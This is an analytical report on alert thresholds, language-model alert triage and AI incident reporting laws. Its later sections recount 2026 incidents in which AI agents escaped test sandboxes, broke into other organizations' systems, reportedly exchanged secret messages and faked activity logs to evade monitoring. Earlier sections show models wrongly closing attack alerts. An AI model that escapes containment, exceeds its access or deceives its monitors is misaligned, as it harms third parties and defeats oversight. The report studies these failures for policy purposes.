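A correct exclusion should stay, however old it is, if the software that caused the false alarms is still in use. The results are more worrying for rules that are the only ones in the collection for a particular attack technique. Maintainers have more reason to review exclusions in these rules, because no other rule covers the technique if an exclusion is mistaken. Yet they had kept 63 of 71 such exclusions (89%), compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) where other rules covered the same technique. The study found no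 sign of extra care, but with only eight removals in the smaller group, it could have missed a moderate difference.

One rule flags a step that both backup software and ransomware take. It has gained 27 exclusions, of which 24 are still in force. Maintainers respelled the other three without reconsidering them. One of the exclusions is deliberately broad, and according to a comment in the rule, each organization should narrow it to the programs it uses. The broad version has been in place for three and a half years, and an organization that copies the rule without reading the comment also copies the gap in detection.

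The study covers only the text of rules, so it cannot show how many attacks the exclusions have hidden on real networks. Its automatic test for new exclusions also makes mistakes. One of the researchers checked a sample of 58 by hand and confirmed 48. A security operations center that tunes rules for its own network may review them more or less often than volunteers do. Some exclusions depend on conditions that an attacker could arrange, so the missed events may not be random.

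Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend giving each exclusion an expiry or review date, and warning maintainers before they narrow the only rule for a technique. If an exclusion expires too early, the false alarms return, which shows that the exclusion is still needed. A center could also log the excluded alerts outside the analysts' queue, so that a reviewer could later see what the exclusion had removed.

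### Ranking instead of a cutoff

The earlier calculation of how much analysts gain by starting with the highest-scoring alerts depends on scores that reflect each alert's chance of being real, and in practice someone has to find such scores.

Risk-based alerting, a method popular among users of the security software Splunk, rates an alert partly by the other alerts around it. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic mean little separately, but together on one computer in one day they suggest a break-in. Companies have reported large gains, including a rise from 7% to 33% in the share of alerts that were real, but each report covers a single deployment.

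Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, ran the first systematic test. They scored each alert in five ways:

- the severity level that the rule's author had assigned
- the number of alerts on the same machine at about the same time
- the number of different rules that those alerts came from
- how rare the alert was
- how irregular its timing was

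They then ranked the alerts in eight data sets by a weighted average of the five scores, choosing the weights for each data set from the results on the other seven.

The researchers measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The combined score had a mean AUROC of 0.92, against 0.72 for severity alone. In the data set with the lowest base rate, 44 of 9,186 alerts were real, and the top tenth by combined score contained 43 of them. The top tenth by severity would have contained about 29.

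A ranking with a high AUROC can still place a real alert too low for anyone to read, because AUROC averages over all the real alerts. If a ranking put 43 of the 44 real alerts at the top and the last one below all 9,142 false alerts, its AUROC would be 0.98. When there is only one real alert, an AUROC of 0.92 means that 8% of the false alerts rank above it. On a day with 24,000 alerts, that would be about 1,900 false alerts, and a team that can open only 432, like the one in Illinois, would not reach the real one.

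Missing one alert doesn't always mean missing the attack, since many attacks set off several. But the two most useful scores, the number of nearby alerts and the number of different rules behind them, are both higher for attacks that set off many alerts. They would probably not have helped analysts in Illinois find the cryptocurrency miner that set off one alert among 24,921.

The data sets were also easier than a working center's alerts. The share of real alerts ranged from 0.5% to 98% across the sets, compared with 0.01% in Illinois. The researchers left out another set, with 2 real alerts among 130,000, because its results would have been unstable. This was statistically sound, but it excluded the case most like a standing threat detection system. Seven of the eight sets came from simulated networks, and the eighth combined a real company's ordinary activity with a simulated attack.

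The best version of the score is also slow, because it uses alerts that arrive after the one being scored. Analysts typically have to wait half an hour or more. When the researchers used only earlier alerts, the mean AUROC fell to 0.75, barely better than severity alone. Uetz and colleagues consider this trade-off manageable, but a center that has to react within minutes would lose most of the benefit.

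A more complex ranking can do worse than a simple one. *CT0* (2026) describes a test of a machine-learning model on 1.59 million alerts from simulated networks. When analysts could review only a quarter of the alert groups, the model's ranking kept 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks, while ranking by simple counts kept 42.4%. A random quarter would have kept about 25%, so the model tended to rank groups linked to attacks below the others.

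### Triage by language models

A language model can read an alert, search the logs for related activity, and then close the alert or pass it to an analyst. It can also look up what a machine is for, so it might recognize benign triggers that nobody has written an exclusion for. But analysts may never review an alert that the model closes by mistake. Ndichu and colleagues surveyed research on AI alert screening and found that only a small share of the 87 main studies had evidence from working security operations centers. Most used public benchmarks or simulations.

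In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, 225 of them caused by an attack. The researchers tried five common ways of organizing the model's work, from a single quick pass to repeated self-checking. The best dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst 70.2%. Asking the model to check its own answers made the results worse. One self-checking method corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 correct ones to wrong.

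The model often treated an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. When its searches found no records, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. But a search can also come back empty because the model looked in the wrong place.

The researchers then divided the work among several agents. One proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. With the same model, it missed 3.1% of the attack alerts (7 of 225) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, so the way the model investigates matters a great deal. But two detection rules had produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so escalating everything from those two rules would have missed only five. Nearly all the attack alerts also came from scans, which a center can often block automatically,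 so the test shows little about how well the system would recognize a quiet break-in.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 4, on a simulated network modeled on Google's. The model cut false positives from about 33 a day to 3. It also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found, so those attacks disappeared from the analysts' queue.

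Canale then improved the detectors and restricted what the model could close. Severe signals and high-risk alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close the rest only when it was highly confident. In three simulated networks, the detectors found 127 attacks. Because of the restriction, 102 of them, about four-fifths, would have reached analysts whatever the model decided. The model lost none of the other 25, while false positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, it lost 4 of 23. If it loses attacks at the combined rate of 4 in 48, it had about a one in nine chance of losing none of the first 25, so that result may have been luck.

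The detectors were still the weaker part of this system, and better triage cannot catch an attack that never raised an alert. On attack types that Canale had not used when tuning the rules, the whole system found 17% of attacks, compared with 61% in the first three simulations.

Training a model to close false alarms can also set a poor threshold without anyone choosing it. Canale trained a small model with reinforcement learning, in which a program gets points for good decisions. The model earned one point for closing a false alarm and none for passing it to an analyst. It lost one point for closing an attack and earned half a point for passing it on. With these scores, closing an alert earns more points on average whenever the chance of an attack is below 40%, as if a miss were only one and a half times as bad as a needless review. The ten-to-one weighting discussed earlier would put the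 threshold at 9%. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from attack types it had never seen. Afterward it closed between 43% and 86%, depending on the run. Canale suspects the scoring caused the increase but could not confirm it.

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) tested a system on real alerts from a large company's security operations center. The system repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to match analysts' past verdicts, and accepts a version only if it misses no threat among 100 earlier alerts. When tested on 150 later alerts in each of four scenarios, it caught every threat in three scenarios and 80.7% in the fourth, so a perfect record on past alerts did not guarantee one on new alerts. One scenario had only five threats among its later alerts, and a system that missed 30% of threats would still catch all five about one time in six.

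The test also used the analysts' verdicts as the correct answers. If an analyst had wrongly closed a real threat, the test counted it as harmless and marked the model correct for closing it too. Analysts in the experiment by Moosmann and colleagues dismissed about one real threat in six, so these hidden errors could be common. A model trained this way would repeat them, and its measured detection rate would still look excellent.

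The best evidence on how analysts work with such a tool comes from Microsoft's test of its own product. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports on 167 security analysts randomly assigned to sort suspicious emails with or without Microsoft's AI agent. If the agent made no errors, analysts who had to read only the emails it flagged would find 6.5 times as many malicious ones per minute as unaided analysts. When the agent was less accurate and more of the emails were malicious, the gain was about threefold.

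Bono also planted wrong verdicts. Analysts who saw the agent's "harmless" label on malicious emails missed 46% of them, while unaided analysts missed 17%. Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reading emails the agent has cleared, and the product closes such emails automatically. But automatic closure would miss all of these malicious emails, including the 54% that analysts caught despite the wrong label.

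An agent that finds 80% of malicious emails, roughly what Microsoft measured internally, would close the other fifth. With 1,000 reported emails a week, 12% of them malicious as in Microsoft's sample, the agent would close about 24 malicious emails a week without an analyst seeing them. Unaided analysts missed 21% of malicious emails, so the total number of misses might not rise much. In the trial, the detection rate was 70% with an 80% accurate agent and 79% for unaided analysts, but the trial was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

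Product announcements are much weaker evidence. Rapid7 (2025), which sells security monitoring, advertises a "99.93% benign alert closure rate." If that means the share of harmless alerts that its system closes, a system that closed every alert would score 100%. If it means the share of closed alerts that were harmless, closing every alert at the Illinois center would score 99.99%. Neither number would measure how many alerts about real attacks the system had closed.

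The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared analysts with and without a Dropzone AI product in simulated scenarios. Those with the product worked 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. The comparison group makes this better evidence than a closure rate, but an overall accuracy figure does not separate missed attacks from false alarms.

### Graded warnings

A graded warning tells people how likely or serious a threat is, not only whether to act. It can preserve trust when nothing happens, but it doesn't make the detector more accurate.

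In the experiments by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated led to a large penalty if they froze. A computer program advised them, and the researchers varied how often its advice to salt was a false alarm. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly affect whether people followed the advice or how well they decided. Both very frequent and very rare false alarms led to worse decisions. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice improved both compliance and decisions. A warning service may therefore benefit more from stating the probability than from slightly reducing false alarms.

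The US color-coded terror alert system shows that grading alerts is not enough if the lowest grades are never used. The government introduced the system in March 2002 with five levels, from green for low risk to red for severe. The national level moved between yellow, the middle of the scale, and orange, but never fell below yellow, so the country was in effect always on alert. The government used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain.

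The colors also lacked most of what made the road forecasts useful. Participants in the experiments got a probability, had a specific decision to make, and found out the next day whether the road had frozen. A traveler who heard that the level was orange had no probability, little idea what to do differently, and no way to tell afterward whether the level had been right. The officials who set the level had little reason to lower it, because they would be blamed if an attack followed.

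DHS dropped its color-coded threat levels in 2011 and replaced them with alerts that describe a particular threat, recommend actions and expire on a set date. The threshold for an alert was so high that DHS issued none in the first four years. In December 2015 it added a lower grade, the bulletin, for general threats, and then renewed the bulletins repeatedly. But officials had to decide at each expiry date whether to continue the warning, which the color system had never required.

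Grades can hide misses as well. If officials announce a 5% chance of an attack, most people will reasonably do nothing, and an attack the next day would not prove the estimate wrong. Attacks are too rare to check such estimates against, so officials could underestimate the danger for years without anyone being able to show it.

### Planted tests

Airports test baggage screeners with software that inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the machine shows that it was a test. If the screener clears the bag, the machine records a miss and notifies the screener. Supervisors can then estimate each screener's detection rate, which they couldn't do from real threats because those are far too rare.

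Planted threats also make targets less rare, which should reduce the misses that rarity causes. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets once targets were rare again. They also found that rarity changes people's threshold for reporting a target, not their ability to tell targets from other objects. Practice that makes people more willing to report a threat will therefore tend to increase false alarms, which a center may have to accept if it uses planted threats to reduce misses.

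Tests also take time. If a team can read 288 alerts a day and one in ten is a test, the team reads about 29 fewer non-test alerts. Fewer tests would take less time but would leave targets rare.

Planted tests measure misses much more efficiently than random checks. Suppose a language model closes 24,000 alerts a day and one in 10,000 of them is real. A center that rechecks 100 closed alerts a day would find a mistake about once every 100 days, by which time the model would have closed about 240 real alerts. If the system instead catches all of 59 simulated attacks planted by the center, the center can be 95% confident that the system misses fewer than 5% of attacks of that kind.

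The last three words are an important limit, because nobody can plant a threat that no one has thought of. Staff may also learn to recognize the tests, as analysts do when they dismiss alerts from hired testers by looking up an approved address. And a test covers only the steps after the point where it enters. A fake alert placed in an analyst's queue shows whether the analyst would respond, but not whether an exclusion would have stopped the real alert or a language model would have closed it. To test those, the center has to imitate the attack on the network. BioWatch's daily test samples likewise check the laboratory but not the collectors or the officials who receive the result.

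### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Effect on false alarms | Effect on misses | Would anyone notice the misses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | Stops them in the stated circumstance | Hides any attack that fits the exception | Rarely, unless someone reviews the exclusion or logs what it removes |
| Ranking | Moves most of them down the list | Loses real alerts that rank below the point where staff stop reading | Only if staff also sample low-ranked alerts |
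| Language-model triage | Removed two-thirds to nine-tenths in Canale's simulations | Ranged from none of 25 attacks to 12 of 39 in the same simulations with Gemini 4 | Seldom through random checks; more often through simulated attacks |
| Graded warnings | Leaves the number much the same but may reduce the loss of trust | People may ignore a low grade before a real event | Hard to tell, because one event cannot prove a low probability wrong |
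| Planted tests | May increase them | Reduces misses of familiar threats | Yes, for the kinds of threat tested |

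## What triggers an alert about an AI incident

Officials depend mostly on AI companies to tell them about AI incidents (events in which an AI system's behavior or use causes serious harm or nearly does). At the end of 2026, they can learn of an incident through a legally required report, a company's decision to tell police about a user, a voluntary public disclosure, or a press story that ends up in a database.

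So far, these channels have failed to trigger on real incidents, whereas BioWatch raised 149 alarms without an attack. In the summer of 2026, two companies announced that their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into other organizations' computers. California had the only US state law on such incidents then in force, and an official at the agency that administers it said the break-in by OpenAI's agents did not meet the law's threshold for a report.

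### California's four triggers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. Frontier developers are companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines four kinds of incident. The examples below are invented, and a court might read the definitions differently.

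| Trigger | Just inside | Just outside |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) that results in death or injury | A thief copies the weights and uses the model in an attack that injures one person | A thief copies the weights and sells them, and nobody is hurt |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk," which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of conduct | A model carries out a cyberattack without human oversight and does $1.1 billion of damage | The same attack does $900 million of damage |
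| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | An agent escapes control and shuts down hospital equipment, and a patient dies | An agent escapes control and copies another company's files |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | A model doing routine work falsifies its records to hide dangerous activity | A model does the same in a test designed to tempt it into deception |

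Legislators chose to make the first three triggers require actual harm. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes they made to address opposition to the bill, including limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm." This limit removes nearly all false alarms, but most reports can arrive only after someone has been hurt.

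SB 53 also has a faster deadline, which requires a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This deadline applies only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident. If a thief has the model's weights and seems about to use them, the developer has nothing to report on a literal reading, because nobody has been hurt yet. The deadline can speed up warnings about an incident that is still doing harm or a model that is deceiving its developer, but it does little to speed up warnings about other near misses.

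A report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal through which members of the public can also file reports. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public, so it can keep up with developers' reports even if the public submits a large number.

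Two other channels bring in information that doesn't have to meet the incident definition. Large developers (more than $500 million in annual revenue) send Cal OES a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Employees who work on such risks can tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public, and the law protects them from retaliation.

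Nobody outside the state government knows how many incident reports have arrived. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and Cal OES's first annual summary is not due until January 2027. Even then, a count of zero could mean either that nothing met the definition or that developers had not reported incidents that did. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, the Assembly committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

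A developer has little financial reason to over-report, unlike the banks in Takáts's model. The maximum civil penalty, which legislators cut from $10 million to $1 million, is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) warn that California will have to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also write that how the state triages that information is one of the choices that will shape how it manages AI risks for years.

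### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and a similar Illinois law both take effect on January 1, 2027, so neither has produced any required reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The main difference from California's reporting rules is the deadline, which is 72 hours in New York according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The insurance publisher IRMI lists the same four items for reports in New York and California, and the public can also file reports in New York.

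Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. An auditor might find an incident that the developer had missed or kept to itself. Neither California nor New York provides for finding incidents this way. Forkast reports the Illinois deadlines, and KPMG names the agency in charge.

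| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Sender | Receiver | Deadline | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Frontier developers | Cal OES | 15 days; 24 hours to police or a similar authority for imminent danger | None; first summary due in 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Begins January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | None yet |
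| Illinois SB 315 | Begins January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the law | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | None yet |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; fines possible since August 2, 2026 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office of the European Commission | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None found |

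The European Union has a lower threshold. Under its AI Act, a serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or to serious harm to health, property or the environment. The definition also covers a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk must report such incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

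A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for the first report of an incident. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They are supposed to report when they suspect with reasonable likelihood that their model was involved.

If a user follows a chatbot's wrong medical advice and dies, the death could count as a serious incident in Europe, where the definition includes harm that a model causes indirectly. It would not count in California, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it and one death is far below what the law treats as a catastrophe. An AI error that stopped a city's trains for an afternoon would probably not count under the European rule on infrastructure, because the operator could reverse the disruption,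 but it would count if a passenger died as a result. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of rules and proposals, concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law.

### The agent incidents of 2026

The two companies' disclosures provide the best test so far of these definitions. They also show who noticed what, and how long it took.

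| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's incidents takes place, and nobody notices |
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, says an AI agent has breached its systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its own models were responsible |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic searches its test records and finds three incidents |
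| July 27 | Anthropic notifies its testing partner and tries to reach the three organizations affected |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| August 10 | A Cal OES official tells legislators that OpenAI's incident did not meet the reporting threshold |
| October 14 | The European Commission's requests for information become public |
| December 4 | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations |

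OpenAI (2026) announced that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's live systems, looking for the answers to a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself and was already investigating when OpenAI made contact. OpenAI said its security team had also noticed the activity. A week later, it added that the models had used accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. It said it was notifying the services' owners.

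OpenAI had seen irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, but outsiders do not know how it responded. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent assessment in late August, but OpenAI limited it to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated or fixed the problem. As at Target in 2013, a warning sign seems to have come before much of the damage, and the public record does not show why the warning did not prevent it.

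Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Four of the six affected the same organization, where the model reached several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner. The two organizations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

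Nobody read the records of the April incident for about three months. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring or a more thorough review could have revealed the problem sooner. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline would not have shortened this delay, because the 15 days begin when a developer discovers an incident. A company that reviews its records carelessly can therefore report very late without missing the deadline.

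Anthropic's figures also give a base rate, which is rare in this field. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If an automatic monitor had caught all six and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless runs, it would have raised about 141 false alarms, and only about 4% of its alerts would have been correct. The base rate for ordinary use could be very different, because these runs tested hacking ability without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public products, and all six stemmed from the same faulty setup.

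Meta has since disclosed unauthorized access by its systems too, and Reuters has linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. SB 53 did not cover these cases either, according to Mission Local.

### Did OpenAI have to tell California?

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that OpenAI's incident "did not meet the threshold." Based on what is known, he was clearly right about three of the four triggers. Nobody reported an injury, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion.

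The fourth trigger, deception, is harder to rule out because it requires no injury. The law excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior," meaning deception of the developer, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly, reporting that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. According to Mission Local's account of the independent assessment, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. If they did so to escape OpenAI's monitoring, the exclusion may not apply.

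OpenAI could still argue that the deception did not show a "materially increased catastrophic risk," a phrase that SB 53 does not explain further. The models were trying to get the answers to a test, which is far from causing 50 deaths. But they had also defeated their containment and broken into another company. Snow spoke about two weeks before the assessment appeared, so he could not have considered its findings. Cal OES later told Mission Local that the law is not intended to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

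Anthropic's incidents are a clearer case, because none of the four triggers seems to fit them. Nobody reported an injury, the company describes no attempt by the models to deceive it, and the models mostly treated the systems they attacked as part of the exercise.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. But OpenAI chose whom to tell and when. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since opened an investigation. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident.

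### Does European law cover research tests?

The European Commission has gone further than California, though it has not yet opened a formal case. Its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organizations in the EU.

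On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales, which for either company would be far more than California's $1 million.

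Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the case as raising doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape a test environment. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both companies' models were being tested when they escaped, so either company could argue that the exemption applies even though the harm occurred outside the laboratory.

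One reply to that argument is that the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the systems the agents entered were real. But the act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and neither company planned for its models to reach anyone else's systems. A stronger reply is that some of the models may already have been on the market. OpenAI distinguishes GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, from a "pre-release" model, and Anthropic's three included Opus 4.7 as well as an internal research model. A test of a model already on sale is harder to call pre-market research, so whether the exemption applies could depend on the model.

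The Commission could also avoid deciding whether each escape was a reportable incident. People familiar with its thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would make them evidence about a company's general safety practices. A company could then face a fine over a test even if it had no duty to report what happened in it.

The outcome matters beyond these two companies because developers test their most capable models before release, often with the usual safeguards switched off. If the exemption covers whatever happens during such tests, the AI Office will have to rely on voluntary disclosure for some of the events it most needs to know about.

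### Tumbler Ridge and referrals to police

None of the reporting rules above is aimed at a user who seems dangerous, so an AI company mostly decides for itself whether to call the police. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August 2025, software looks for conversations in which someone may be planning to hurt others and sends them to human reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may refer the case to the police.

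OpenAI's system flagged a user in British Columbia who, the Wall Street Journal later reported, had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some wanted to alert Canadian police, but managers decided against it. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but told nobody outside the company because it saw no credible or imminent plan to cause serious physical harm.

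On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. Two were family members at home, and the others were five children and a staff member at the local secondary school. The attacker then died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting, and the public learned about the banned account from the Journal's report about ten days after the attack.

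Later that month OpenAI wrote to the Canadian government that it had made its criteria for referral more flexible. A user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time for the company to consider the danger serious enough to refer. OpenAI said it would have referred the account under the new criteria. It also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact, and disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban, which it discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

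The detector and the first stage of triage both worked in June 2025. The miss came from the threshold for telling the police. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may well have been right that nothing was imminent. Requiring an imminent threat suits an emergency call, but it tends to screen out someone who is becoming dangerous slowly.

It is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the household several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned to the lawful owner. A report from OpenAI might have led them to look again, or they might have added it to a file they already considered closed.

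The new rule should catch more people like the attacker, but it will also send police to more people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year over violent content and five of those users later attack someone (these numbers are invented). Referring all 10,000 to police would include all five attackers, with a precision of 0.05%, or one real threat in every 2,000 referrals. A stricter rule that referred only 100 accounts, including one of the five, would have a precision of 1% but miss the other four.

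A false alarm can harm users as well as waste an analyst's time. Police may question or search the home of someone who was writing a novel or venting anger, and people in distress may stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it could bring police to their home. To judge the new rule, the public would need to know how many accounts OpenAI reviewed, how many it referred, and what police found. The number of referrals alone would show that the threshold had moved, but not whether the additional referrals were useful.

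### Why incident databases don't give rates

Public databases collect incidents that no law requires anyone to report. Editors of the AI Incident Database accept submissions from the public and build entries largely from news stories. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and describe incidents in the news. In 2025 it proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory. If national authorities adopt the framework, they can compare reports more easily, but it does not require companies to submit them.

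A database and a law can classify the same event differently. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the monitor, covers Anthropic's three incidents and treats the unauthorized access itself as the harm. In California, that access would count under the harm-based triggers only if it had caused injury or catastrophic damage.

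The entry also shows how much an incident count depends on the unit. It combines events at three organizations in six test runs with three models. The OpenAI case is even harder to count. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local, and they also used accounts on other services. One database might correctly record a single incident while another records one for each organization, also correctly.

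Dates cause a similar problem. The OECD entry is dated September 1, although the events took place between April and July. Someone counting entries by month could see a rise in September that reflected only when the entry appeared. Anthropic began looking because of OpenAI's announcement, so a cluster of disclosures in July and August may reflect companies starting to search their records rather than a change in how their agents behaved.

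Even a complete list of known incidents would not give an incident rate, because calculating one also requires the total number of uses. If recorded incidents rise by 50% while AI use doubles, incidents per use have fallen by a quarter, provided that people notice and report the same share of them. Usually nobody knows whether that share has changed. Anthropic could calculate a rate for its own tests because it knew it had searched 141,006 runs. A database built from news stories lacks a count of the conversations and tasks in which nothing went wrong, or in which something went wrong but nobody checked.

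## What the evidence implies for AI incident alerts

A company or agency that watches for AI incidents has to decide how many events to record and how many to escalate to someone who must act on them. Low precision, meaning that many alerts are false alarms, is a good reason to limit escalation but not recording. The evidence best supports recording widely, escalating few events and auditing a sample of those not escalated, although an audit finds fewer missed incidents than one might expect.

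### The case for escalating few alerts

Three premises support a high threshold for escalation:

1. Most of the events that a monitor flags will be harmless.
2. The people who receive alerts can investigate only a limited number.
3. Repeated false alarms make those people less likely to respond to a real one.

The first premise would hold even if the base rate were much higher than Anthropic's figure of six break-ins in 141,006 test runs. That figure came from one kind of test with one faulty setup. Nobody knows the real base rate, and it may be rising as companies give AI agents longer tasks and more access. At Anthropic's rate, a monitor as good as the first section's example detector would have a precision of about 4%. If break-ins were ten times as common, its precision would be about 30%. Break-ins would have to be about 24 times as common for half of its alarms to be real.

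The premise is weaker for alerts that someone has already screened. California gets only reports of events that a developer believes meet a narrow definition, so most of these reports should describe real incidents even if nearly all the developer's internal alerts were false.

AI can do much of the triage, which weakens the second premise. A language model can read every alert, but it can also close alerts about real attacks without anyone noticing, as happened in Canale's simulations. People still have to do the slow work after triage, such as contacting a company whose systems an agent has entered.

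Automated monitors miss some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An office that used AI to sort its monitors' alerts would still need staff to take reports from people.

The behavioral evidence for the third premise is mixed. People keep responding to unreliable alarms when they can check them quickly, and some AI alerts are easy to check. A reviewer may be able to confirm from a log within a minute that an agent had permission to open a file, but working out whether a user means what they wrote about killing someone could take days. Nobody appears to have measured how false alarms affect the people who receive AI incident alerts, and Sidhu and colleagues list the balance between sensitivity and alert fatigue as an open problem.

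The argument holds without its third premise. If staff have time to read only 1,000 of 100,000 alerts, they must choose which 1,000, however much they trust the monitor. But this limit applies only to what people read, and a computer can still store the other 99,000.

### The case for a low threshold

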